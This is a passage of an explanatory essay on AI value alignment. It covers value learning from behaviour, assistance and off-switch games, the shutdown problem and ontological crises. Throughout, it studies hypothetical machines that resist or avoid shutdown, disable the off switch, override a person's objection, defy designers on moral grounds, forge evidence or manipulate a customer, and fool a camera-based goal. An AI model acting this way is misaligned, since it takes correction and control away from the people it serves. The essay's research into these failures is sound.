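If the whole Tall Order is true, designers lose control over what the machine values. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if moral realism is true, a machine that was a genuine moral agent would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would have a duty to disobey instructions that conflicted with that truth. This would be reassuring only if the moral truth were good for people.

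Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom in which the right thing to do is maximize pleasure. A machine that acted on this truth would convert matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human bodies are far from that arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested that designers who could still choose the machine's values compromise by reserving the Milky Way for people and devoting the rest of the accessible universe to pleasure. A machine compelled to do what was best would have no reason to offer that compromise.

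Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though it might not involve harming anyone. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) describes a hypothetical case in which machines designed to be friendly come to understand the universe better than people do, realise that people don't matter, and set them aside. Dung says that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably shouldn't resist it. But a person who heard from a machine that extinction was good would have good reason to suspect an error in the machine's moral reasoning before accepting the conclusion.

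Häggström thinks people should assign a probability to the Tall Order. Someone who gave it a 25 per cent chance of being true, and would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, could lower her estimate to 7.5 per cent, but no further. She should lower it by less if she thinks the moral truth might itself require human extinction.

### Where human values came from

People who worry that moral truth might not favour them are judging it by values they already have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that those values are unreliable. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking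 arguments apply similar reasoning to values, because natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it matched any moral truth.

If an argument like this succeeded against all human values, designers could not avoid it by telling a machine to follow whichever moral theory is correct, because the judgement that machines ought to do so would be equally suspect. Dale and Saad find such sweeping arguments less plausible than narrower ones, such as those against favouring one's own group or species. They also stress that an argument can matter even if it fails. One that deserves only some credence can still change how confident designers should be in a moral view, and a bad one can still change a machine's values.

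Developers might train a machine to have decent values without exposing it to debunking arguments. It could then encounter those arguments on the internet after release and change its mind about those values. Hiding the arguments might not help, because a capable machine could reconstruct them, or infer from their absence that its makers feared them. Training it to accept some debunking arguments has risks too. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts, it might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

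A machine that changes its values in response to good arguments may also change them in response to bad ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine will improve its values by thinking about them, because its conduct will depend on how well it tells good arguments from bad. That is a strong point for the knowledge-first view, even if its defenders can't show that moral knowledge always motivates action.

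### Shared knowledge and identical copies

Leventov defended a version of the knowledge-first view in a 2023 forum post, *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*. In his account, agents make predictions and plans, and a goal is a predicted state of the world within a plan, which the agent may abandon at any step. He therefore wants to align the models that produce the plans. He divides these roughly into methodology (including epistemology and ethical deliberation), science (how the world works), and facts about the world's present state. He argues that if people and machines shared all of these, they should in principle arrive at the same plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

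Leventov is right that shared goals are not enough. Two people who both want everyone to be happy may disagree about what happiness is, how to recognise it, and whether animals count, and a machine could differ from us on all of these. But he includes ethics among the things people and machines must share, so his proposal relies on more than knowledge in the ordinary sense. Without ethics, the gap between "is" and "ought" returns, since the farmer and the council can agree about every fact about the river and still disagree about how much the farm matters.

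A commenter offered a counterexample. Two copies of an agent will compete, although they are identical, if their environment has enough resources for only one.

Suppose the town has two identical floodgate controllers, North and South, but only enough electricity to run one. They use the same methods and agree about every fact, including which of them is North. Each values its own continued operation.

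| Outcome | Utility to North | Utility to South |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps running | 1 | 0 |
| South keeps running | 0 | 1 |

Both machines follow the rule "keep me running", but "me" refers to a different machine in each case, so their preferences are opposite. Learning more won't help, because they don't disagree about the facts. If each instead valued having one working controller at the gate, both outcomes would be worth 1 to both machines, and they could toss a coin to decide which one keeps running. The conflict arises because each machine's values refer to itself, so it would also disappear if both valued only the total number of paperclips.

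Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat" and said his post should have taken better account of game theory. He could add that a shared ethics might tell both controllers to toss a coin even if each wanted to survive, but their agreement would then come from a shared view of fairness strong enough to override self-interest.

The example also matters for machines that learn values from people, since many human wants refer to the person who has them. The farmer wants his own farm to stay dry, and he wants to stay alive. A machine that copied the second want literally would value its own survival and might compete with him. Its designers would presumably want it to value the farmer's survival instead.

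### Understanding values and caring about them

Language models have made the difference between knowing what is good and caring about it a practical question. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that these models undercut some older warnings about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 could usually tell which outcomes people would consider good, and generally understood what a request meant instead of taking it literally. Barnett read Yudkowsky and others as saying that human values would be very hard to specify in a form that a machine could use. Designers now seemed able to get a fairly good specification by asking a language model.

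Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the warning. They had expected a very capable machine to understand what people want, but doubted that anyone could make it care. Bensinger had made the same point ten years earlier in a post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

This answers the claim that understanding human values makes a machine safe, but Barnett did not claim that. He also expressly denied accusing the earlier writers of predicting that machines would fail to understand people. He argued that a model's judgements could serve as the specification that designers had been missing, and he seems at least partly right about this. A designer who once had to define happiness in code can now ask a language model to score another system's plans, and the model will reject a plan to fill the world with smiling mechanical figures.

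The judge still has to be right about unfamiliar plans. A powerful system that searches for high scores may find plans that the judge wrongly approves, and training on those scores could teach the system to pursue the judge's approval instead of the good of the people the plans affect.

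## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

A machine that judges plans on people's behalf has to learn what they want from evidence, and the most plentiful evidence is their behaviour. Suppose a keeper worked the town's floodgate by hand for years before the engineers installed their program, and the engineers now want the program to learn her values from her logbook. On nights with a certain kind of weather, she opened the gate if the spill would cost the farm less than 30 and kept it shut if the spill would cost more.

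Perhaps she thought the river had a 0.3 chance of surging and that a flooded town would be a loss of 100. But a chance of 0.6 and a loss of 50 give the same expected loss of 30, and would have led to the same entries. The engineers can work out the product of the two numbers from the logbook, but not the numbers themselves.

This matters because the program has a better forecast than the keeper had, and they want it to serve her values rather than just copy her actions. Suppose new instruments show that the chance of a surge on such nights is really 0.1, and that tonight's spill would cost the farm 7. If the keeper put the loss of the town at 100, keeping the gate shut has an expected loss of 10, so by her values the program should open it. If she put it at 50, the expected loss is 5 and the gate should stay shut. To serve her values, the program must therefore know which part of her conduct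 came from them and which from her beliefs.

### Separating beliefs from values

The engineers might ask the keeper to choose between £10 if the river surges and £10 if it doesn't. If she takes the second offer, she apparently thinks a surge is less likely than not. But this follows only if £10 is worth the same to her either way. If a surge would flood every shop and leave her nowhere to spend the money, she might take the second offer even though she expected a surge.

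Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined it in 1990. The statistician Leonard Savage had proved in 1954 that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had one definite set of probabilities. The probabilities are unique, however, only on the understanding that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that understanding, one can take any other probabilities Q that are above zero in every state and define

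V(s,a) = P(s) · U(s,a) / Q(s)

Then Q(s) · V(s,a) equals P(s) · U(s,a) in every state, so every act keeps its expected utility. Raising the chance of a surge from 0.3 to 0.6 halves all the utilities with a surge and multiplies those without one by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. A farm loss of 20 becomes 10 in a surge and 35 otherwise, so the expected loss is still 20. The keeper's choices will therefore fit both descriptions, whatever offers the engineers design.

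The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which an agent ranks possible pieces of news by how welcome they would be. The mathematician Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated when such a ranking yields utilities and probabilities, and how far it determines them. Usually it leaves some freedom. On a scale where the keeper's present outlook counts as 0, one can replace P and U with

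P′ = P · (1 + cU) and U′ = U / (1 + cU)

for any constant *c* that keeps 1 + *c*U above zero. Suppose she gives the town a 0.3 chance of flooding, with a utility of −70, and a 0.7 chance of staying dry, with a utility of 30. Setting *c* to −1/70 turns these into a 0.6 chance with a utility of −35 and a 0.4 chance with a utility of 52.5, and every piece of news keeps its place in her ranking. Only if her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit would *c* have to be zero.

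There may still be a fact about what the keeper believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If she really expected a surge six times in ten, the description that uses 0.3 is wrong about her, and she might say so if the engineers asked. Researchers have also tried to infer a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports, but any such method has to assume something about how the two combine to produce a choice.

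### A planner and a reward

Computer scientists call inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long done something similar with records of what people buy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually narrow the possibilities by assuming that people choose the best option, or at least choose better options more often.

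Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her skill and biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. They suppose the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Each of the following pairs of planner and reward function would produce every entry in the keeper's logbook.

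| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does whatever best serves the reward | Losses to the town and the farm count against an act |
| Does whatever worst serves the reward | Losses to the town and the farm count in favour of an act |
| Ignores the reward and follows the keeper's habits | Nothing counts for or against any act |
| Does whatever the reward favours at that moment | Acting exactly as the keeper does counts in favour |

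Any reward function fits her behaviour when combined with the planner that ignores rewards. So whatever a machine does to try to serve her, there is some reward function, consistent with everything it has seen, under which its result falls short of the best possible by at least half the maximum possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not pick out the sensible pair. Like Solomonoff, they measure simplicity by program length. If a pair fits the keeper's conduct, applying its planner to its reward produces that conduct, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the conduct. Adding an empty reward to that program takes only a few more symbols and gives the third pair in the table, which must therefore be among the shortest. Two minus signs turn the first pair into the second, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the keeper from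 someone who wants to drown the town but fails every night.

The shortest program for her conduct may have to include her real values, since they produced that conduct. But one can still call the whole program the planner and attach an empty reward to it.

The proof ignores differences of a few bits, and it assumes a programming language in which these manipulations are short. Under Solomonoff's weights, a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times more probable, so the proof alone doesn't show that the sensible pair would be less probable than the others. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a conjecture, which they defend, that the sensible pair is considerably longer. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program that only reproduced a shopper's behaviour would include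 this effect. A sensible account of her must also identify it as a mistake and specify its size for each good. Even if the conjecture is false, the second pair remains a problem, because it is about as short as the first.

### When the assumed model of error is wrong

In practice researchers do assume a model of how people choose, and a slightly wrong model can badly distort the rewards they infer. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is very wrong. However, this person's departures from the model have to fall on exactly the actions that the observer recorded. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error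 in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

The researchers tested this in simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and tried to infer from its flights where the pad was. They first assumed a near-perfect pilot, and their estimates improved as they gradually mixed the players' real habits into the model. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and a person's values are surely harder to infer.

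Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less hopeful in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts later rewards, or about how actions affect the world, the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more away from the true one. At that distance, the two have almost nothing in common. An error about how randomly the person acts is harmless.

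A tiny error about how someone discounts future rewards can grow into a large one. Suppose a woman values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of an immediate one. She gets a reward of 900 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a step later, so she is indifferent to visiting. An observer who assumes a rate of 91 per cent could explain her indifference by inferring that the reward for entering is 910. At her real rate, that reward would make each visit worth 10. If the rewards and penalties were all a thousand times larger, a machine acting on the inferred reward might send her in and out of the room all day.

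Hong and colleagues had concluded that errors about discounting do only limited damage. The two teams disagree partly because they measure damage differently. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be numerically close and still opposite, such as 0.01 and −0.01 for the same act, and that Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits the data best. However, Skalse and Abate's result covers every possible reward function, including ones like the woman's that no real person is likely to have. They suggest that ruling out some of these functions might restore a guarantee, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

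Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task. The inferred reward works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator does, but the error remains no matter how many more demonstrations there are.

An observer may not even be able to tell that someone is biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, simulated users who choose repeatedly among options and learn which ones succeed. A user who notices only half of all successes treats an option that succeeds 80 per cent of the time exactly as an accurate user treats one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The researchers gave several classifiers 10,000 records of each kind of user, with up to 800 choices each, and the classifiers were right half the time,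 no better than guessing. An observer who could also see how often the options really succeeded could tell the users apart.

Biechy and colleagues had more success with confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. When they made a favoured option fail repeatedly, unbiased users gave it up and biased users kept choosing it. The two groups were almost completely distinct after 16 rounds if the observer forced the choice, and after 27 if users chose freely. The test does not work for a user who overlooks successes, because she sees failures accurately. They add that real people would not tolerate 16 failures in a row, and that nobody should fabricate results to test them.

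### The assumptions people share

People infer each other's values from behaviour every day. When a woman runs after a bus and misses it, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a 2009 proposal that people understand one another by inverse planning, which means reasoning back from behaviour to the goals that would make it sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone.

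Assumptions of this kind can work very well in a limited domain. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most travellers know roughly how to get where they are going, so assuming they are competent does little harm.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, in discussing earlier work, that a correct model of people's mistakes can even be an advantage. Someone who never makes mistakes will choose chocolate over vanilla every time, whether she likes it slightly more or much more, so her choices don't show how strong her preference is. But if she occasionally picks the wrong flavour, and does so more often when her preference is weak, the frequency of her mistakes shows its strength.

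Language models may have learned many of the shared assumptions from text, since Barnett observed that GPT-4 could usually identify which outcomes people would consider good. The engineers could ask such a model to interpret the logbook. When Biechy and colleagues used a language model as the observer, it scored up to 0.92 at ranking biased users above unbiased ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was less accurate at deciding whether a given user was biased.

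This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because writing is also behaviour. A person who wanted to miss the bus, but always acted against her own wishes, could write "I wanted to catch it". A model trained on text learns how people normally interpret such a sentence, so it starts from their assumptions and does not have to derive them. Those assumptions are probably good enough for simple cases like this one, but the model will also learn people's poor or inconsistent assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases.

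Evidence from inside a mind could settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, researchers could find the answer in her code, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represented it. If she were human, they would first have to work out what her brain signals represent.

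### Whether the assumptions are knowledge or value judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is only partly right. The running woman's desire to catch the bus is a fact about her, and it doesn't imply that she ought to catch it. The assumption that people generally act to get what they want may be part of what "want" means. If so, we need no value judgement to rule out the keeper who longs for a flood.

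Other assumptions are ordinary claims about the world. If the keeper thought the river surged on six such nights in ten, but it surged on only one in ten, flood records can show that she was wrong. A defender of the knowledge-first view can fairly say that the program needs sound methods for finding such errors before it can learn anything reliable about her values.

Suppose a woman smokes, knowing the risks. On one model, she has a bias towards the present and would value the extra years more if she thought clearly. On another, she enjoys smoking and has decided it is worth a shorter life. Both models could predict every cigarette she smokes. A psychologist might find that she regrets smoking on most mornings, which is relevant, but she might also regret on her deathbed the cigarettes she turned down. To decide whether a machine should correct her impatience or respect it, someone has to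 judge how much a person ought to care about her own future.

People disagree even about what counts as rational. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between two pairs of gambles in a way that no utility function can fit. Slovic and Tversky (1974), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A machine that assumes expected-utility theory will treat the original choices as mistakes and try to infer what people would have chosen without those mistakes, even though some would stand by their choices after hearing the argument against them.

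## Learning values under uncertainty and changing concepts

The engineers could leave the interpretation of the keeper's logbook open by building a value learner of the kind Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011). The program would consider several interpretations and revise their probabilities while it runs the gate. Dewey preferred this design to ordinary reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises a reward signal may find ways to collect the reward without promoting what its designers value.

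Before it acts, Dewey's agent considers every history *h* that might follow, meaning everything it might go on to do and observe. It gives each act *a* the score

Σ P(h|a) · Σ P(U|h) · U(h)

The first sum runs over the histories and the second over the possible utility functions. P(h|a) is the probability that the act leads to history h, and P(U|h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given everything in that history. So the agent judges each future using what it would have learned about value by then.

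*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to either a person's workplace or her home. Suppose the drone assigns the workplace a 0.6 probability of being the right place, and a delivery is worth 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Flying straight to the workplace is then worth 0.6. Phoning her first is worth nearly 1, because the drone will go to the right place whatever she answers, so it has a reason to ask even though nobody programmed it to.

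But a careless rule for P(U|h) would ruin this. If the rule is to trust whatever address appears on the order, the drone could change the address to the nearest building, deliver there, and conclude that the customer wanted the sandwich in that building. To prevent this, the designers have to give the drone a theory of evidence that treats a forged address as no evidence about the customer. A longer list of utility functions would not help. LessWrong's page on value learning mentions a harder case, in which a machine changes the values themselves. For example, the drone could persuade its customer to want lunch at the nearest building, and a rule against forged evidence would not cover this because the address would be genuine.

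### Assistance games

The customer in this example only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. In its game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s,a_H,a_R;θ), where *s* is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior probability of each possible value. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises their expected total reward.

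The robot's goal of serving a person stays fixed, while its estimate of what would serve her changes. If she makes coffee every morning, she evidently wants it, and the robot should learn to fetch it for her without adopting that preference itself.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she values, even if that means making a slightly worse choice at first. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes she did what was best at that moment, it will conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, take the average of 0.75, and make 90 more paperclips. The 92 paperclips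 are worth 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that she hardly cares which she gets and make 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

This improves on the logbook, since the keeper was only doing her job and wasn't trying to inform anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner still applies, because the robot has to assume something about how the human turns her wishes into actions.

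Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals, usually fewer than 20. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in an environment like Minecraft, where a player has one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans in mind and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the rewards, and searches ahead through those predictions. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house by placing or removing blocks 200 times. With the assistant, the player completed 80 per cent with 158 such actions. A standard reinforcement learning method failed completely at the same task, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. Real players also needed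 fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant had an advantage in the game because its training houses and the test houses came from the same collection, so its prior suited the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still follows the convention that both players know the prior, although nobody has a collection of human values from which to draw a prior.

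### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what people want might let them switch it off for the same reason that the drone phones its customer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4, or 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If she makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4, or 3, so it is still the best option.

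| Robot's probability that the act is good | Person's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 6.5 |

With a prior of 0.95, the robot still defers to a faultless person but no longer to the one who errs. In general, if *p* is the robot's probability that the act is good and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The robot therefore defers when *p* is between *e* and 1 − *e*. In this range, it expects the person to be wrong less often than its own best guess.

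Suppose the 0.95 is a mistake and the act is good only 60 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once will produce an average value of 9, but the true average is 2, and waiting would have averaged 3. When the act is harmful, the person would have stopped it seven times in ten, but the robot acts without giving her the chance, even though its only objective is to serve her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. A car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. In their model of an adult's mistakes, the chance that she allows an act worth U is

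1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 30 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake would err only about once in 4,800 times if 100 were at stake. The robot would have to be about 99.98 per cent sure of itself before it ignored her. That would be very reassuring if people really did make fewer mistakes about more important things. They may do so when choosing a house, but it is harder to believe when they have to judge a technology that nobody has seen before.

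A perfectly rational person can also press the switch wrongly because the robot has seen something she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes serves such a person best by avoiding shutdown. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information may even make the robot defer less.

Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what anyone wants can't tell which acts are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers have to get its degree of uncertainty right.

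### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Even a small chance that a person's answer is wrong can lead an AI to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant called Rob that can book Alice an expensive hotel or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is certain to be right. If there is a probability ε that her answer misleads Rob, perhaps because of a bad phone line or because she deceives herself about what she likes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob books the hotel without asking.

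Neth grants that Rob is reasonable not to ask if his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's values correctly in advance, since the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already objected that the approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions.

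Neth also doubts that a machine would always choose to learn. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. Exact revision requires more computation than any realistic machine can do, and a machine that knows it may make mistakes in revising can sometimes rationally refuse evidence.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a simple game to show that a mistake in the form of the reward can also stop a robot from deferring. A bold plan is worth 2 − 52θ and a cautious one is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the bold plan is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It is as uncertain about θ as a sound robot would be, but it values the bold plan at either 2 or 54,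 both better than 1. The human's orders can only give it information about θ, so no order, including one to shut down, will change its choice. Disaster follows in 5 per cent of games. The average loss of 2.5 per game is more than the 2 that anyone could gain, so people would do better never to switch on any of these robots.

Carey finds that the human can come out ahead if engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown instruction whatever it calculates. The human orders the cautious plan and shuts down any robot that disobeys, which yields 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes sound robots shut down as well as faulty ones. A reward equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so a trivial benefit, such as reusing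 the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

A false belief may spoil any machine's plans, but if the machine infers its goal instead of having a fixed one, a false belief can also change what it tries to achieve. Neth's and Carey's robots all have the aim that most people would choose for them, and they go wrong because of what they believe about people or about the reward. This is probably the best argument in the formal work for the knowledge-first view. It does not fully establish that view, because a designer who assigns a low prior to high losses for the farm has already made a judgement about value, which flood records cannot correct. Carey's hard-wired switch also protects people without requiring the robot to have true beliefs about their values.

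### When the robot has learned enough

If the robot's beliefs keep improving, it stops deferring once *p* rises above 1 − *e*. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, which was responding to Russell's group at Berkeley.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the difficulty in their own model, where the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, read a year of the person's messages, and then decide for itself with a 5 per cent error rate. In the original example, this would be worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.05) = 5.5, compared with 3 for deferring to someone who errs 30 per cent of the time.

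If the robot really would be right 95 per cent of the time, perhaps nobody should complain. The danger is that it can become confident and wrong when the utility functions it considers don't include the true one. Suppose the floodgate controller assumes that opening the gate will cause the farm a loss of either 20 or 40. One night the chance of a surge is 0.5, so keeping the gate shut has an expected loss of 50. People are asleep in the barn, and the farmer rings to beg the controller not to open the gate. The controller treats the call as strong evidence that the loss is 40 rather than 20, but it opens the gate because either loss is less than 50. More calls would only make it more confident that the loss was 40.

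A better reasoner would suspect that its model lacked a hypothesis if the model implied that a farmer who stands to lose 40 would behave like this once in a billion nights. That is a good reply, but the designers must have reserved some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and the controller must work out what that something is. Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating cannot produce a new guess applies here to guesses about what people value.

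A machine could have reasons to obey other than uncertainty. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, recalls that on a walk his dog picked up something it wanted to eat, but dropped it when he told it to. A machine that similarly preferred to shut down when asked could comply even if it were certain of everything else. Thorstad also argues that, as with power-seeking, a machine that tends to resist shutdown need not do so when the result would be catastrophic, because concern for human welfare could outweigh that tendency. But developers would have to train the machine to have the preference or the concern, so this solution depends more on its values than on its beliefs.

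### Goals after a change of world-model

Every utility function discussed so far refers to things the machine already has a concept of, such as farms, hotels and paperclips. If the machine replaces the world-model that contains those concepts, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

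Suppose designers build a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and write its goal in terms of a simple physics in which atoms are little balls and each element has its own weight. In this physics, diamond is a lattice in which every atom weighs 12 units and bonds to four others like it. The machine then adopts a better theory, in which an atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons. Atoms with six protons usually have six neutrons, but a few have seven or eight and weigh 13 or 14. A stone made of these heavier atoms is diamond if diamond requires atoms with six protons, as chemists would say, but not if it requires atoms of weight 12. Hardly any natural stone would have revealed the difference. A jeweller would accept atoms of weight 13, but not a ring made of atoms of weight 14, because those are radioactive.

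The next theory may not treat atoms as basic objects. If the machine searches its new model for little balls and finds none, it will calculate that every plan yields zero diamond and will have no reason to prefer one plan to another. This would happen because the machine learned some physics, without anyone tampering with its values.

De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. The machine estimates the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one, then gives each new state the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. It chooses the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, if the machine translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get the same prediction as the new model gives.

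De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers there are five. The best translation in ten runs of his program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

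The diamond example also shows that a translation can preserve predictions without preserving what people cared about, because heavy and light carbon may behave alike in every experiment the old physics could describe. Choosing between them requires knowing why people wanted diamond. In ordinary life, people adapt their values to new concepts without much trouble. For example, they still value tables after learning that they are mostly empty space. De Blanc suggests finding out how people do this.

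### Pointing at the world

A designer could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, since camera images remain camera images whichever theory of physics the machine adopts. De Blanc notes that AIXI's reward channel works this way, but he finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them. A machine whose goal is for its camera to show diamonds, for example, could meet that goal with a photograph of diamonds taped over the lens.

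So the goal has to refer to the diamonds themselves, which the machine never observes directly but infers from its sensors. John Wentworth's 2020 LessWrong post names both this difficulty and its source in its title, *The Pointers Problem: Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables*. A latent variable is something a model assumes to exist in order to explain observations. The farmer cares whether his sheep are healthy, and the vet's report matters to him only as evidence of their health.

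A fairly simple part of the solution is to have the machine score a plan by how many diamonds its present model predicts, instead of by what it predicts its future sensors will show. Taping a photograph of diamonds over the lens would then not improve the score, because it changes the sensor readings but not the predicted number of diamonds. But someone has to find the part of the model that represents diamonds. A programmer who wrote the model by hand knows where that is, but a model learned by a neural network comes without labels and may represent diamonds in a scattered way or in combination with other things.

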